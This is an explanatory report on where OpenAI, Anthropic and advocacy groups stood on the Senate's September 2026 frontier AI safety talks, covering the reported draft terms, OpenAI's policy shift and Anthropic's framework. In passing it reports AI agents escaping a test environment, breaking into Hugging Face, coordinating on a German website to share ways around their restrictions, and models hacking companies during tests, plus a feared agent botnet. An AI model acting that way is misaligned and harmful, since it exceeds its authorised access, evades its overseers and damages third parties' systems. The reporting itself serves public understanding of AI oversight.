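# Where AI companies and industry groups stood on the Senate's AI safety talks of September 2026

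## The Senate talks and the requirements under discussion

In September 2026 three United States senators were negotiating an artificial intelligence (AI) safety bill. They were John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat in the talks. They wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make biological or nuclear weapons. Their bill would have covered only frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In the United States, a few frontier developers make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

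The news site Semafor reported on September 14 that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical. The senators had published no text by then, so outsiders knew about the bill only from a few public remarks and from what unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists told reporters. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

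### The negotiators and the Commerce Committee

Thune mattered because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor. Cruz controlled an earlier step, the committee's agenda. Klobuchar's presence reflected the need for Democratic votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and the newsletter AI Tech Brief said in March that Republicans would have to win over at least seven Democrats to pass a national AI law. Klobuchar had limited time to deliver those votes. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Senate's Tech Policy Heavyweights Eye Exit, Signaling New Era* (2026) listed her among the senators who were retiring or seeking other office.

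All three negotiators belonged to the Commerce Committee, according to the roster in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-284* (2026). Maria Cantwell of Washington was the committee's ranking member, which meant she led its Democratic minority when it took up a bill. She was not one of the core three, but she commented on the legislation and wanted federal scientists to test the models. An agreement that Klobuchar accepted and Cantwell opposed could still have run into trouble in committee.

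The committee had a claim to the subject because it oversees the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the federal government's own AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). It was a small base for a regulator, and a bill that Cantwell and three colleagues reintroduced in February 2026 would have established it in law only to develop voluntary guidelines, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. In July, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

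Federal review of new models was also voluntary, while the senators were discussing powers that a company could not decline. The law firm Mintz, in *AI* (2026), describes President Donald Trump's June 2 executive order as a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. That summer, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI ran further safety tests. A White House official then said that the administration had given no formal "green light" and that the company had not needed one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

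To become law, a bill like theirs would normally go first to a markup, where committee members propose amendments and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Both chambers would then have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override a veto. Bills approved in committee often never become law. Cantwell complained in 2025, in remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published, that seven bills had cleared the committee the year before and then "got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. One of them, a bill by Klobuchar and Thune, was also connected with NIST.

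### From a cancelled markup to renewed disagreement

In late June, Cruz was planning a July markup but had not said which proposals it would include, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). That markup did not happen. On July 30, Klobuchar said at a hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, as Whitford (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex. The committee's agenda for the first week of August had a package of children's online safety bills, and Cruz confirmed that the frontier AI markup would have to wait until after the recess. *It's the Final Countdown*, in the lobbying firm newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly, listed the issues lawmakers still had to settle, which made up most of the bill: mandatory safety testing, government oversight and risk mitigation requirements.

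Events over the summer made delay harder to defend. In July an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

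The most hopeful report of the month came on September 10, when Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote for Semafor that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, repeated the report the same day and added that, according to Semafor's sources, the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections and Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. The resignation cannot be where the bill came from, since Klobuchar had promised one in July and Cruz had already postponed a markup, but it may well explain the sudden hurry.

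The optimism had lasted about a day when Semafor published a second report on September 11. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the legislation should go and predicted a "rocky road ahead". Cantwell had posted her concerns on X two days earlier. Gold still judged the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. Cruz said only that the committee might hold a markup in September.

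Congress had little time to resolve disputes before the elections of November 3. The House planned to sit for one week before then, and the Senate for three. By September 16, Semafor's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut".

### The reported terms

Nearly everything known about the bill's content comes from two Reuters articles by the same reporter. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) set out the main terms on September 11, and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added detail on September 14. Rozen's sources, all unnamed, were Senate aides, lobbyists and one person familiar with the deliberations, and she stressed in both articles that the senators were still negotiating.

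The central requirement was a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The idea comes from negligence law, where a court usually applies it after someone has been injured, by asking whether the defendant was careful enough. The committee also knew it from the Kids Online Safety Act, one of the children's bills on its August agenda, which contains a duty of care. Two Senate aides told Reuters for the September 11 article that AI developers would come under such a duty, and one said that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks".

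Three days later, a Senate aide and a lobbyist now said that companies would have to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions. This is a heavier demand than a duty to design with a goal in mind, which a developer could meet by pointing to its intentions. To demonstrate precautions, it would need evidence that somebody else can examine. Outsiders cannot tell whether the senators changed the draft between the two articles or Reuters learned more about it. A local radio report of September 19, KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), gave another description, in which developers would have to assess and report serious risks as well as take steps to prevent harm.

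Reuters could not establish what would qualify as "reasonable", and the duty's effect depends mostly on how that word is defined. If a developer could satisfy the duty by following its own safety policy, the law would mainly make existing promises enforceable. If the standard came from the government, or from a court that looked at the practices of the industry's most careful company, some developers would have to change how they test and release models. Neither article mentioned a penalty for breaking the duty or explained whether people who were harmed could sue under it.

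The senators had also not settled which kinds of catastrophe the bill would cover. Cruz wrote on X that the legislation would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks as well. The difference matters because the incidents that had alarmed Congress over the summer were break-ins to computer systems. Read literally, Cruz's wording would not cover what OpenAI's agent did in July.

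The September 14 article also described a possible role for the commerce secretary, whom the first article had not mentioned. According to the same aide and lobbyist, the senators were debating whether to let the secretary request proof that a developer was meeting its duty of care, and send government auditors to test a company's products directly. If the secretary requested proof, the company would still choose what to measure, run the tests and write up the results, whereas auditors would produce their own results. CAISI would be the obvious source of auditors, although neither article named it. They referred only to the department's "in-house AI safety researchers".

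This part of the bill came closest to what a negotiator said publicly. Klobuchar said in a statement that her aims included "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". Neither Klobuchar, in her statement, nor the unnamed sources specified when the testing would happen. A secretary who could demand proof only after a release would have much less influence over a developer than one who could demand it before.

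The most forceful term would let the government block the release of certain models it deemed unsafe. A Senate aide and the person familiar with the deliberations told Reuters on September 11 that negotiators wanted this power. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, Reuters reported, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist taking part in the negotiations. The September 14 article repeated these details without adding to them, and how much power the government would have was still under discussion.

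If an official could block a model first and leave the company to sue, the model would presumably stay off the market during the case. Developers release new models every few months, so a long case could take up most of a model's commercial life. If the government had to persuade a judge before blocking a model, the delay would favour the developer. Reuters' wording, in which companies "challenge that decision", fits the first arrangement better, but a reporter's paraphrase of an aide is weak evidence of how a statute would be structured.

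The bill would also have preempted some state laws, meaning that states could no longer enforce them. Two Senate aides told Reuters on September 11 that part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks posed by AI models", and one gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. The September 14 article attributed the same point to a Senate aide and a different lobbyist, and placed it in the part of the bill on the federal courts.

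By the aides' account, the draft would override only "certain" state laws, and a state law on, say, bias in hiring software would have survived. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which retold the Reuters story for the technology site The Next Web, omitted that qualifier in its opening summary, saying the draft would "override state AI laws". Nobody had said publicly which state laws on frontier models the draft would override.

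Finally, the bill would have applied only to models with the most advanced capabilities. Existing laws draw that line by the amount of computation used in training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with another federal draft called the Great American AI Act, cites a threshold of more than 10^26 operations. That draft would also have exempted developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less. A computation threshold lets a company know before it finishes training whether the law will apply. A threshold based on capabilities tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered.

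Reuters gave no threshold of either sort for the Senate bill, only examples of companies. Its first article named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models, while its second named only Anthropic and OpenAI. The difference was probably due to editing. Companies such as Google, Meta and xAI could not have learned from either article whether the bill would cover their next models.

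### Support without a text

The senators themselves confirmed much less than their aides did. Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress could "put guardrails around" the more consequential threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. Cruz confirmed the talks and their biological and nuclear focus, and Klobuchar confirmed the talks and the testing. In the statements Reuters carried, none of the three mentioned a duty of care, a power to block releases or an override of state laws.

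No Senate text was public in mid-September, which limits what anyone can say about the companies' positions. A company might support the talks, meaning it wants the three senators to reach an agreement. It might also support federal rules for frontier models in general, or a particular text, with its definition of "reasonable", its threshold and its procedure in court. Only support for a particular text commits a company to anything a reader could check. By contrast, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced their own AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July, so a company that endorsed or criticised that bill was talking about provisions that anyone could look up.

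OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national rules on September 9, two days before Reuters described any of the Senate terms, so that call cannot by itself count as an endorsement of them. The company may have known more than the public did. At least one lobbyist was taking part in the negotiations, so some interested parties had seen or heard the terms before the press reported them, but Reuters did not say whom the lobbyists represented. A developer's private view of the draft could therefore have been better informed than its public statements and quite different from them.

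## OpenAI's support and what it asked for

### The Semafor report

OpenAI's reputation as the main corporate supporter of the talks comes largely from one sentence. On September 14, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in Semafor's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the company "remains most supportive" of the Senate Commerce Committee talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because the negotiations could let the industry police itself. The article mainly warned that Congress had no consensus on regulation, even though AI chief executives had seemed to line up behind it over the weekend.

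The ranking is the reporters' judgement. They attributed the worry about self-policing to the sceptics, but stated OpenAI's position with no quotation or source beside it. "Most supportive" is also a comparison, so a company could rank first among developers and still dislike much of the draft.

OpenAI's actions in the preceding week fit the description. On September 9 it emailed a number of congressional offices, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report that LaCasse cited. The next day Gold reported that frontier labs and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff feedback on the unpublished draft. Gold did not name the labs, but OpenAI was lobbying so hard that it was very probably one of them, so it may well have known what it was supporting.

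Sceptics feared that companies would write their own rules. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. OpenAI had also publicly asked for binding standards a week earlier, so the disagreement was over what the standards would contain and who would write them.

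### Lehane's post of September 9

Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that Congress should pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Lehane, a former Democratic strategist, is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and top lobbyist. He promised work on a national law, state laws until Congress acted, voluntary standards agreed with other laboratories, and compatible standards abroad.

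Lehane wanted the national rules to be "capability-based", so that a developer's duties would depend on what its models could do. The rules would include common testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear requirements for reporting incidents. He also asked for more national preparedness and for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable AI on their own. He wrote that this was not yet happening in a fully autonomous form, and he opposed pursuing it until it was safe.

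Lehane left the details of most of these demands to legislators, but he was more specific about two. He wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. He also wanted developers to have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". In the second Reuters article, published on September 14, a Senate aide and a lobbyist said the Senate bill would make companies demonstrate reasonable precautions. Lehane did not mention a duty of care, but his demand about safeguards was close to what the draft reportedly required.

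Lehane's other specific demand was that developers promptly notify, in writing, any other organisation their models broke into during development or evaluation. The rule would apply if a model got around the organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. It would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach in July but not a failed attempt, and it would not require developers to tell the public. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, although OpenAI was still working out which ones.

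The rules would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and would exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier. Lehane also warned against letting safety law become "open-weights policy by another name". Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot then recall the model or monitor how people use it. A law that required continuous monitoring of every use could therefore end open release without mentioning it.

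Lehane reassured readers that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. But he also predicted in the same post that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach today's frontier. If Congress fixed a capability threshold at the level of today's best models, open models would eventually cross it. They would stay exempt only if the threshold rose with the frontier, but then in a few years the rules would no longer cover models as dangerous as today's best. Lehane did not say which kind of threshold he preferred.

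Lehane also did not endorse a federal bill. He wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which left OpenAI to decide what counted as "materially". He named none of the proposals and did not mention Thune, Cruz or Klobuchar. By adding that "we cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good", he signaled to negotiators that the company would accept a flawed bill, but he did not say which flaws it would accept. He also did not mention the government's power to block a release or the override of state laws, two of the most disputed terms in the reported Senate draft.

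The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* incorrectly included mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment among the rules OpenAI wanted imposed on itself and its competitors. Such a gate holds a model back until it passes tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Lehane mentioned one once, as something OpenAI had introduced for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, before "broader internal deployment", which is wider use inside the company. He did not ask Congress to require it of anyone. The rest of The Next Web's list matches the post.

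### From voluntary testing to mandatory rules

In March 2025 OpenAI had asked for nearly the opposite, when Lehane (2025) submitted its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. He proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", probably through a reimagined US AI Safety Institute, the body that became CAISI. In return, participating companies would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

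The submission was mostly about competition with China. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and warned that such a "patchwork" could slow innovation and undermine America's lead. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), he said part of the incentive for voluntary testing "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

Congress did not pass the preemption that the industry wanted, and OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws that together act as a national standard until Congress adopts one. He told Politico in the spring of 2026 that he had modelled it on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states while a federal law never passed. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*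 reports that privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because people could not sue over violations.

California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025 after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI told Politico that the company had worked to weaken both. Calvin had opposed OpenAI in that fight, and the company had subpoenaed him over it. But he was "pleasantly surprised" when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that added mandatory outside audits, because he had expected it to push for a version without them. OpenAI's approach in Illinois looked to him like "a deliberate reset" after earlier lobbying that had seemed reactive and haphazard.

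OpenAI changed what it asked of Congress on June 2, 2026, when it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy paper usually known as the Blueprint. It now wanted Congress to require companies to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, secure their unreleased models against theft and protect whistleblowers. Large frontier developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. OpenAI had asked for protection from liability in 2025, but in the Blueprint it opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

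Under OpenAI's most ambitious proposal, Congress would permanently establish and fund CAISI, and once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would also certify outside organisations to examine developers periodically, including the models they used only internally. The paper came out in the same week as President Trump's executive order on advanced AI. The order gave the job of evaluating models to the National Security Agency, while OpenAI preferred the civilian scientists at CAISI, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported.

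OpenAI supported mandatory evaluation but wrote that CAISI should recommend mitigations, "not ... approve or block deployments", and that developers should decide whether to release their models. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. If the agency were underfunded, the requirement could therefore only delay a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the same position to Washington that week, planning to argue against government approval of new models and for more money for federal testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

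This is the hardest part of OpenAI's record to reconcile with its support for the Senate talks, since Reuters' sources said the negotiators wanted exactly the blocking power that the company had opposed in June. Lehane moved slightly closer to that position in September, when he wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. But he did not say that a government could enforce them against an unwilling company, and he still recommended the Blueprint as the path to a federal law. OpenAI had not publicly accepted the blocking power, though it may have expected the negotiators to weaken it, or may have been willing to tolerate it to get the rest of the bill.

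The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the Blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depended on methods that did not yet exist. It called the paper a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". That is a little unfair to the CAISI proposal, because OpenAI said mandatory evaluation should wait until the agency was ready, but it is a fair criticism of the audits. OpenAI called for common audit standards without saying what should happen until someone wrote them. Copying the paper into law could therefore have created duties with little immediate effect.

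OpenAI still wanted preemption, but on different terms. In its public policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) supported overriding state laws on frontier safety "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". Under its 2025 terms, companies would have received the same relief by volunteering for tests. If the Senate draft was limited to biological and nuclear threats, as Cruz described it, it would hardly be comprehensive by the standards of the Blueprint, which also covered cyberattacks, loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

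In July OpenAI was still wary of what states might do on their own. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for converging on disclosure, incident reporting and audits. But he warned of "mission creep" and wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. He called the House proposal by Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support", but did not endorse it. Two weeks later, on July 29, Altman told reporters in Washington that he was "certainly" supportive of federal legislation but had not discussed particular proposals with lawmakers (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*).

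OpenAI backed part of a federal bill on September 15, the day after the Semafor report. At a roundtable with lawmakers, Lehane supported the independent audits in Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The bill would also make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to Capitol Releases' *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described Lehane's remarks as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. That may be true of support for a particular bill, but OpenAI had asked for federally required annual audits in the Blueprint three months earlier. Backing part of a published bill was still a firmer commitment than anything OpenAI had said publicly about the Senate talks.

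### The four California bills

In the September 9 post, Lehane endorsed four bills that had passed California's legislature. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks. AB 1405 sets registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 would require companies that synthesise genes or make gene synthesis equipment to follow federal screening standards. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, but did not say which.

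He wrote that all four were "headed to Governor Newsom". The Next Web reported that Newsom had signed two of them on Tuesday, September 8, the day before the post. They were presumably SB 813 and AB 1405, which LaCasse described as recently enacted in a September 10 article. If the date is right, OpenAI endorsed two bills that were already law, so its support could not have influenced the governor's decision. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). AB 1864 had also passed the legislature by the time of the post.

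The bills placed very different requirements on OpenAI. AB 1864 would regulate gene-synthesis companies. AB 1405 regulates auditors, who must join a registry that California has until January 2029 to set up. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate the assessors. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 includes the "kill switch" requirement that was in SB 1047.

SB 1119 affects OpenAI's product most directly. It requires risk assessments, crisis protocols, parental controls, independent audits and a default limit of two hours a day on a child's use of companion chatbots. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. OpenAI had signalled its support for the bill before the post.

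OpenAI's position since July changed most clearly on SB 813. In July, Lehane warned states against highly technical reviews, but two months later he endorsed a state system for designating the organisations that would carry them out. He wrote that he still preferred federal assessment because Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He thought California could help establish the rules if the federal government did not act.

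OpenAI was preparing for a long campaign in the states while it urged Congress to hurry. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported for Axios on September 5 that the company had made three senior hires for state policy. One of them, Jessica Schumer, would cover the Northeast. She is a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. OpenAI did not support every kind of state action, however. The Next Web pointed out that the company had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general to let the state suspend an AI company's operations there.

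### The senators' questions about Hugging Face

Several senators wanted explanations from OpenAI while it was asking Congress for rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same day as Lehane's post. He alleged that the operation behind the Hugging Face breach had been wider than the company had disclosed. Researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The agents had used the site for weeks to communicate with one another and share ways around their restrictions.

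Blumenthal also asked about the outside investigation of the breach, which two research organisations, METR and Redwood, had conducted with information from OpenAI. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that the company had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the operation. He asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything and whether they had seen the complete logs. He also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3 while disclosing that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Blumenthal requested answers by September 24 and used the letter to promote his bill, which would require independent audits.

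On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. LaCasse reported that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on October 1, and called the test that led to the attack "reckless". The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied to the September 10 inquiries that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on the incident and on how it was strengthening its security, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

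None of these three senators was leading the Commerce Committee talks, but Blumenthal's questions bear directly on OpenAI's request. Independent assessment is of little use if the developer decides what the assessor may see, and Blumenthal was alleging that OpenAI had limited an assessor in this way a few weeks earlier.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He cited Astra and company research in which AI agents performed some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also recently called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence.

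The dates support this account of the California endorsements, which came six days after Astra's release. But the jump that Lehane described came too late to have caused OpenAI's larger change, from supporting voluntary rules to supporting mandatory ones. The company had endorsed audits in Illinois by May and called for mandatory federal evaluation in June, three months before Astra. More gradual progress since March 2025 could have persuaded it, and the Blueprint did cite early signs of recursive self-improvement.

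The Next Web offered a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI was asking for rules it already met. The site argued that well-resourced laboratories already did everything on OpenAI's list, and that as federal law the list would become a floor that a large company "steps over" while a smaller one had to build a department to comply. Lehane's post gives this some support, since he presented several of OpenAI's existing safeguards alongside his demands. His exemption for start-ups and small developers weakens the argument, because the burden would fall only on the few companies approaching the frontier with less money than OpenAI.

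The argument also fits some demands better than others. OpenAI already monitored its models, so a monitoring rule would have required little change. But if Blumenthal was right about the limits on METR and Redwood, a legal right of access for outside assessors would have been a real change for the company. OpenAI also could not already have been meeting standards for audits and evaluations, because nobody had written them yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Large companies would probably have had a say in writing those standards, which is closer to what the safety groups feared.

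The best documented of the critics' explanations is that OpenAI wanted relief from differing state laws, which it requested repeatedly. Lehane asked for preemption in March 2025, and the company asked again in June 2026. In July he was still warning that a patchwork of laws would confuse consumers and divert developers' resources. Reverse federalism was another way to pursue uniform rules. The Senate draft reportedly contained some preemption, which gave OpenAI a reason to want the talks to succeed even if it disliked other terms. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because investors generally prefer one predictable set of rules, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted.

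In return for uniform rules, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in 2025 and mandatory evaluations and yearly audits by June 2026. A wish for uniform rules does not explain why it offered more. The most likely reason is that the first offer had failed. Congress had not passed preemption, states were legislating anyway, and Lehane told Politico that the big Democratic states were always going to regulate and the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He also said that a strong government role would give the public confidence in AI, which is a reason to accept stricter rules even without a sudden advance in the technology.

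Scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach explains the timing and wording of the September post better than it explains OpenAI's change of policy. The Blueprint came out seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on July 21. Hawley and Van Hollen made their demands the day after Lehane's post, and nothing suggests he wrote it in reply to Blumenthal's letter, which was dated the same day as the post. But pressure had been building since July, and one demand in the post seems to reflect it. In June OpenAI had proposed mandatory reporting of critical incidents involving "deployed models", which might not have covered a break-in during a test. Lehane's post called for written notice of break-ins "during development or evaluation".

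The seven-week gap is weaker evidence if OpenAI knew about the problem before it told the public. Blumenthal wrote that researchers believed the company had learned of the German website by June, and he quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. In his letter, he asked when OpenAI first knew. If it knew in May or earlier, the company was already dealing with escaped agents when it wrote the Blueprint, and its change of position would look more like a response to what its own staff had seen than a response to public criticism.

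## Anthropic's doubts about the talks and its own draft bill

### The scepticism in September

Gold and Wu covered Anthropic's view of the Senate talks in one clause, writing that the company shared the worry of Democrats and AI safety groups about self-policing. The clause names nobody at Anthropic and doesn't include the company's view of particular terms, such as the duty of care or the power to block a release. Readers have to infer Anthropic's reasons from what it requested before the talks and what it proposed afterwards.

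The complaint about self-policing is hard to square with part of what Reuters had reported three days earlier. If the government could block models it deemed unsafe, companies would not simply be policing themselves. Other parts of the reported draft fit the complaint better. The meaning of "reasonable" precautions was undecided, and a developer might have been able to use its own tests to show it had taken them. Reuters mentioned government auditors as a possibility but did not mention the independent outside evaluators that Anthropic had wanted Congress to require since June. Anthropic wrote then that "self-assessment is not enough", and a bill that relied on developers' own evidence would not have met that standard. This is the most likely explanation for Anthropic's doubts, but it is an inference.

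### The Advanced AI Framework

In June, the same month as OpenAI's Blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed legal duties for the largest developers and, separately, public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the problem to the hobbits' attempt to rouse Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

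The duties would apply to a developer that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations in some other frontier AI rules, so more models would cross it, but the financial tests would exclude nearly every small company.

Anthropic listed four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Cruz had described a bill about biological or nuclear threats, so the two overlapped only on biological weapons.

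Developers would have to test their models for all four risks, publish a safety framework and follow it, and certify each year that they had done so. They would also have to publish a report on their overall level of risk at least every six months. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's trained parameters. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

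Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review that included any disagreements. Anthropic admitted that a mature industry of such evaluators did not yet exist. It also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It wanted published standards for evaluators, consideration of whether to license them, and government or pooled funding so that they would not depend financially on any one developer.

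OpenAI had written that CAISI should not block deployments, but Anthropic asked for the government to have authority to "block or deter" dangerous ones. This request, made in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page that summarises the framework, went beyond anything in current law or the bills then before Congress.

The framework itself was less definite about how this authority would work, because Anthropic gave lawmakers a range of options. In one of them, an agency could act in any of four situations:

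- The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- An assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the developer's safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, Congress could require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, and could forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. For imminent catastrophes, Anthropic suggested either an accelerated court schedule or a provisional remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

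Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it said, preemption should cover only the specific functions that federal law had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and any ambiguity should favour the states. Anthropic had supported several of the state laws in question. Its critics could use this condition to judge the bill it later wrote.

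### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on Saturday, September 12, the day after Semafor reported renewed disagreement in the Senate talks. The publication date can be inferred from *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026), a newsletter published on September 13. Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He did not want them to stop training models altogether.

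Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He accepted that it had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. But he feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned group of more capable agents might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

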